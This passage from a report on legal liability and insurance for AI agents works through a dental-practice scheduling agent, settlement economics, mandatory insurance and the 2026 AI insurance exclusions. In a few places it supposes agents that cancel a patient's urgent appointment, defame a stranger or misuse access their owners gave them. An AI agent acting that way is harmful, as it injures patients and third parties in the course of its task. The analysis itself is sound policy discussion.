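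The effect of liability on average use of AI may matter less than which patients lose access to AI. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which liability meant to protect disadvantaged patients makes physicians use AI less for those patients, while they continue to use it for others. Physicians in this model may also overuse AI when liability is low, underuse it at intermediate levels and overuse it again when liability is high, depending on how strongly liability affects the AI's design.

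A dental practice might similarly stop using its agent for patients with complicated treatment plans, who benefit most from help with scheduling. Legislators could limit this by letting a practice rebut the presumption by showing sensible permissions and supervision, which it can provide for every patient.

### Settling weak claims

A presumption also makes it easier to extract a settlement from a careful defendant. Suppose it costs the clinic $5,000 to sue and the practice $10,000 to defend itself. A careful practice has a 20% chance of losing $40,000, an expected loss of $8,000, so it would save money on average by settling for anything below $18,000. The clinic's threat to sue is credible because it expects to gain $3,000 by going to court.

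Under ordinary negligence, a claimant without evidence would have little leverage over a business that uses an AI agent. A rebuttable presumption would give claimants more leverage, but it does not help people who have suffered no loss or cannot trace the agent. A business's use of agents would therefore not be enough to support thousands of identical demand letters. Bulk claims are more likely after one faulty update has harmed many people.

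Making the loser pay both sides' legal costs would discourage weak claims. The clinic would then expect to lose $4,000 by suing a careful practice, but to gain $34,500 by suing a careless one. However, the clinic often cannot tell which kind of practice it faces, and a small business may be unwilling to risk $15,000 in costs.

Litigation costs alone do not outweigh the benefits of a presumption. If all 50 losses led to lawsuits costing $15,000 each, the total would be $750,000, well below the $2 million a year that the precautions save.

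### Defendants who cannot pay

In the example, a careless household user with $5,000 in savings expects to pay at most $100 a year in damages, even under strict liability, and so will not spend $400 on precautions. The presumption makes precautions worthwhile only for defendants with at least about $23,500. The threshold rises to about $26,700 under strict liability, because even careful defendants pay for every loss.

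Weil and colleagues suggest requiring developers or deployers to carry insurance, which would guarantee victims a minimum level of protection, as car insurance does. This requirement would also lead to more precautions if insurers charged careful customers less.

A presumption should make it attractive to charge careful practices lower premiums. An insurer would expect to pay out $40 a year for a careful practice and $720 for a careless one, a difference of $680. Under strict liability the figures are $200 and $800, a difference of $600. Under either rule, the insurer could offer a discount larger than the $400 cost of precautions, provided it could check which practices were taking them.

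### What insurers cover in 2026

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers often cannot see which models their customers run or whether the controls those customers describe exist. Li adds in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that the risk is hard to price because agents leave sparse records and may behave differently each time.

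Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI and so covered many of the losses it caused, which lawyers call "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how this is changing. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The form's definition of generative AI includes any model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, so the exclusion probably applies to a scheduling agent built on a language model.

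*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes two narrower forms. One excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the other excludes only injury and damage under cover for products and completed work. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had reportedly approved over 80% of such requests by April. Approved exclusions are not necessarily in use yet. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own.

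General liability insurance would probably not pay for the clinic's lost bookings even without an exclusion, because nobody was hurt and nothing was physically damaged. The dental practice should still read its policy, because an exclusion would matter if the agent cancelled a patient's urgent appointment and an infection spread.

Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead of adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But their policies usually require a security event, such as unauthorised access, and harm done by an agent using access its owner gave it may not qualify. Even where a policy covers AI, the limit may be low. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of a $5 million cyber policy that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim.

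Specialist policies fit the clinic's case better. Armilla lists claims over agents' incorrect decisions among the risks its policy covers, and it raised the policy's limit to $25 million in January 2026. That limit is ample for a dental practice but far too low for a provider whose update causes losses in the billions. OpenAI had reportedly secured only up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks.

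Household users have fewer insurance options. Personal liability insurance commonly excludes business-related claims, libel and slander, according to Fortune, so it may not cover a user whose agent defames a stranger. Requiring every household user to buy specialist insurance would be hard to justify while so few insurers offer it.

Some insurers are trying to reward care directly. Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines safety standards, audits designed to make agents fail, and insurance priced according to the system's safety. Dental practices could get similar discounts by showing an insurer their permission settings and activity reports, which they would also need to rebut a presumption.
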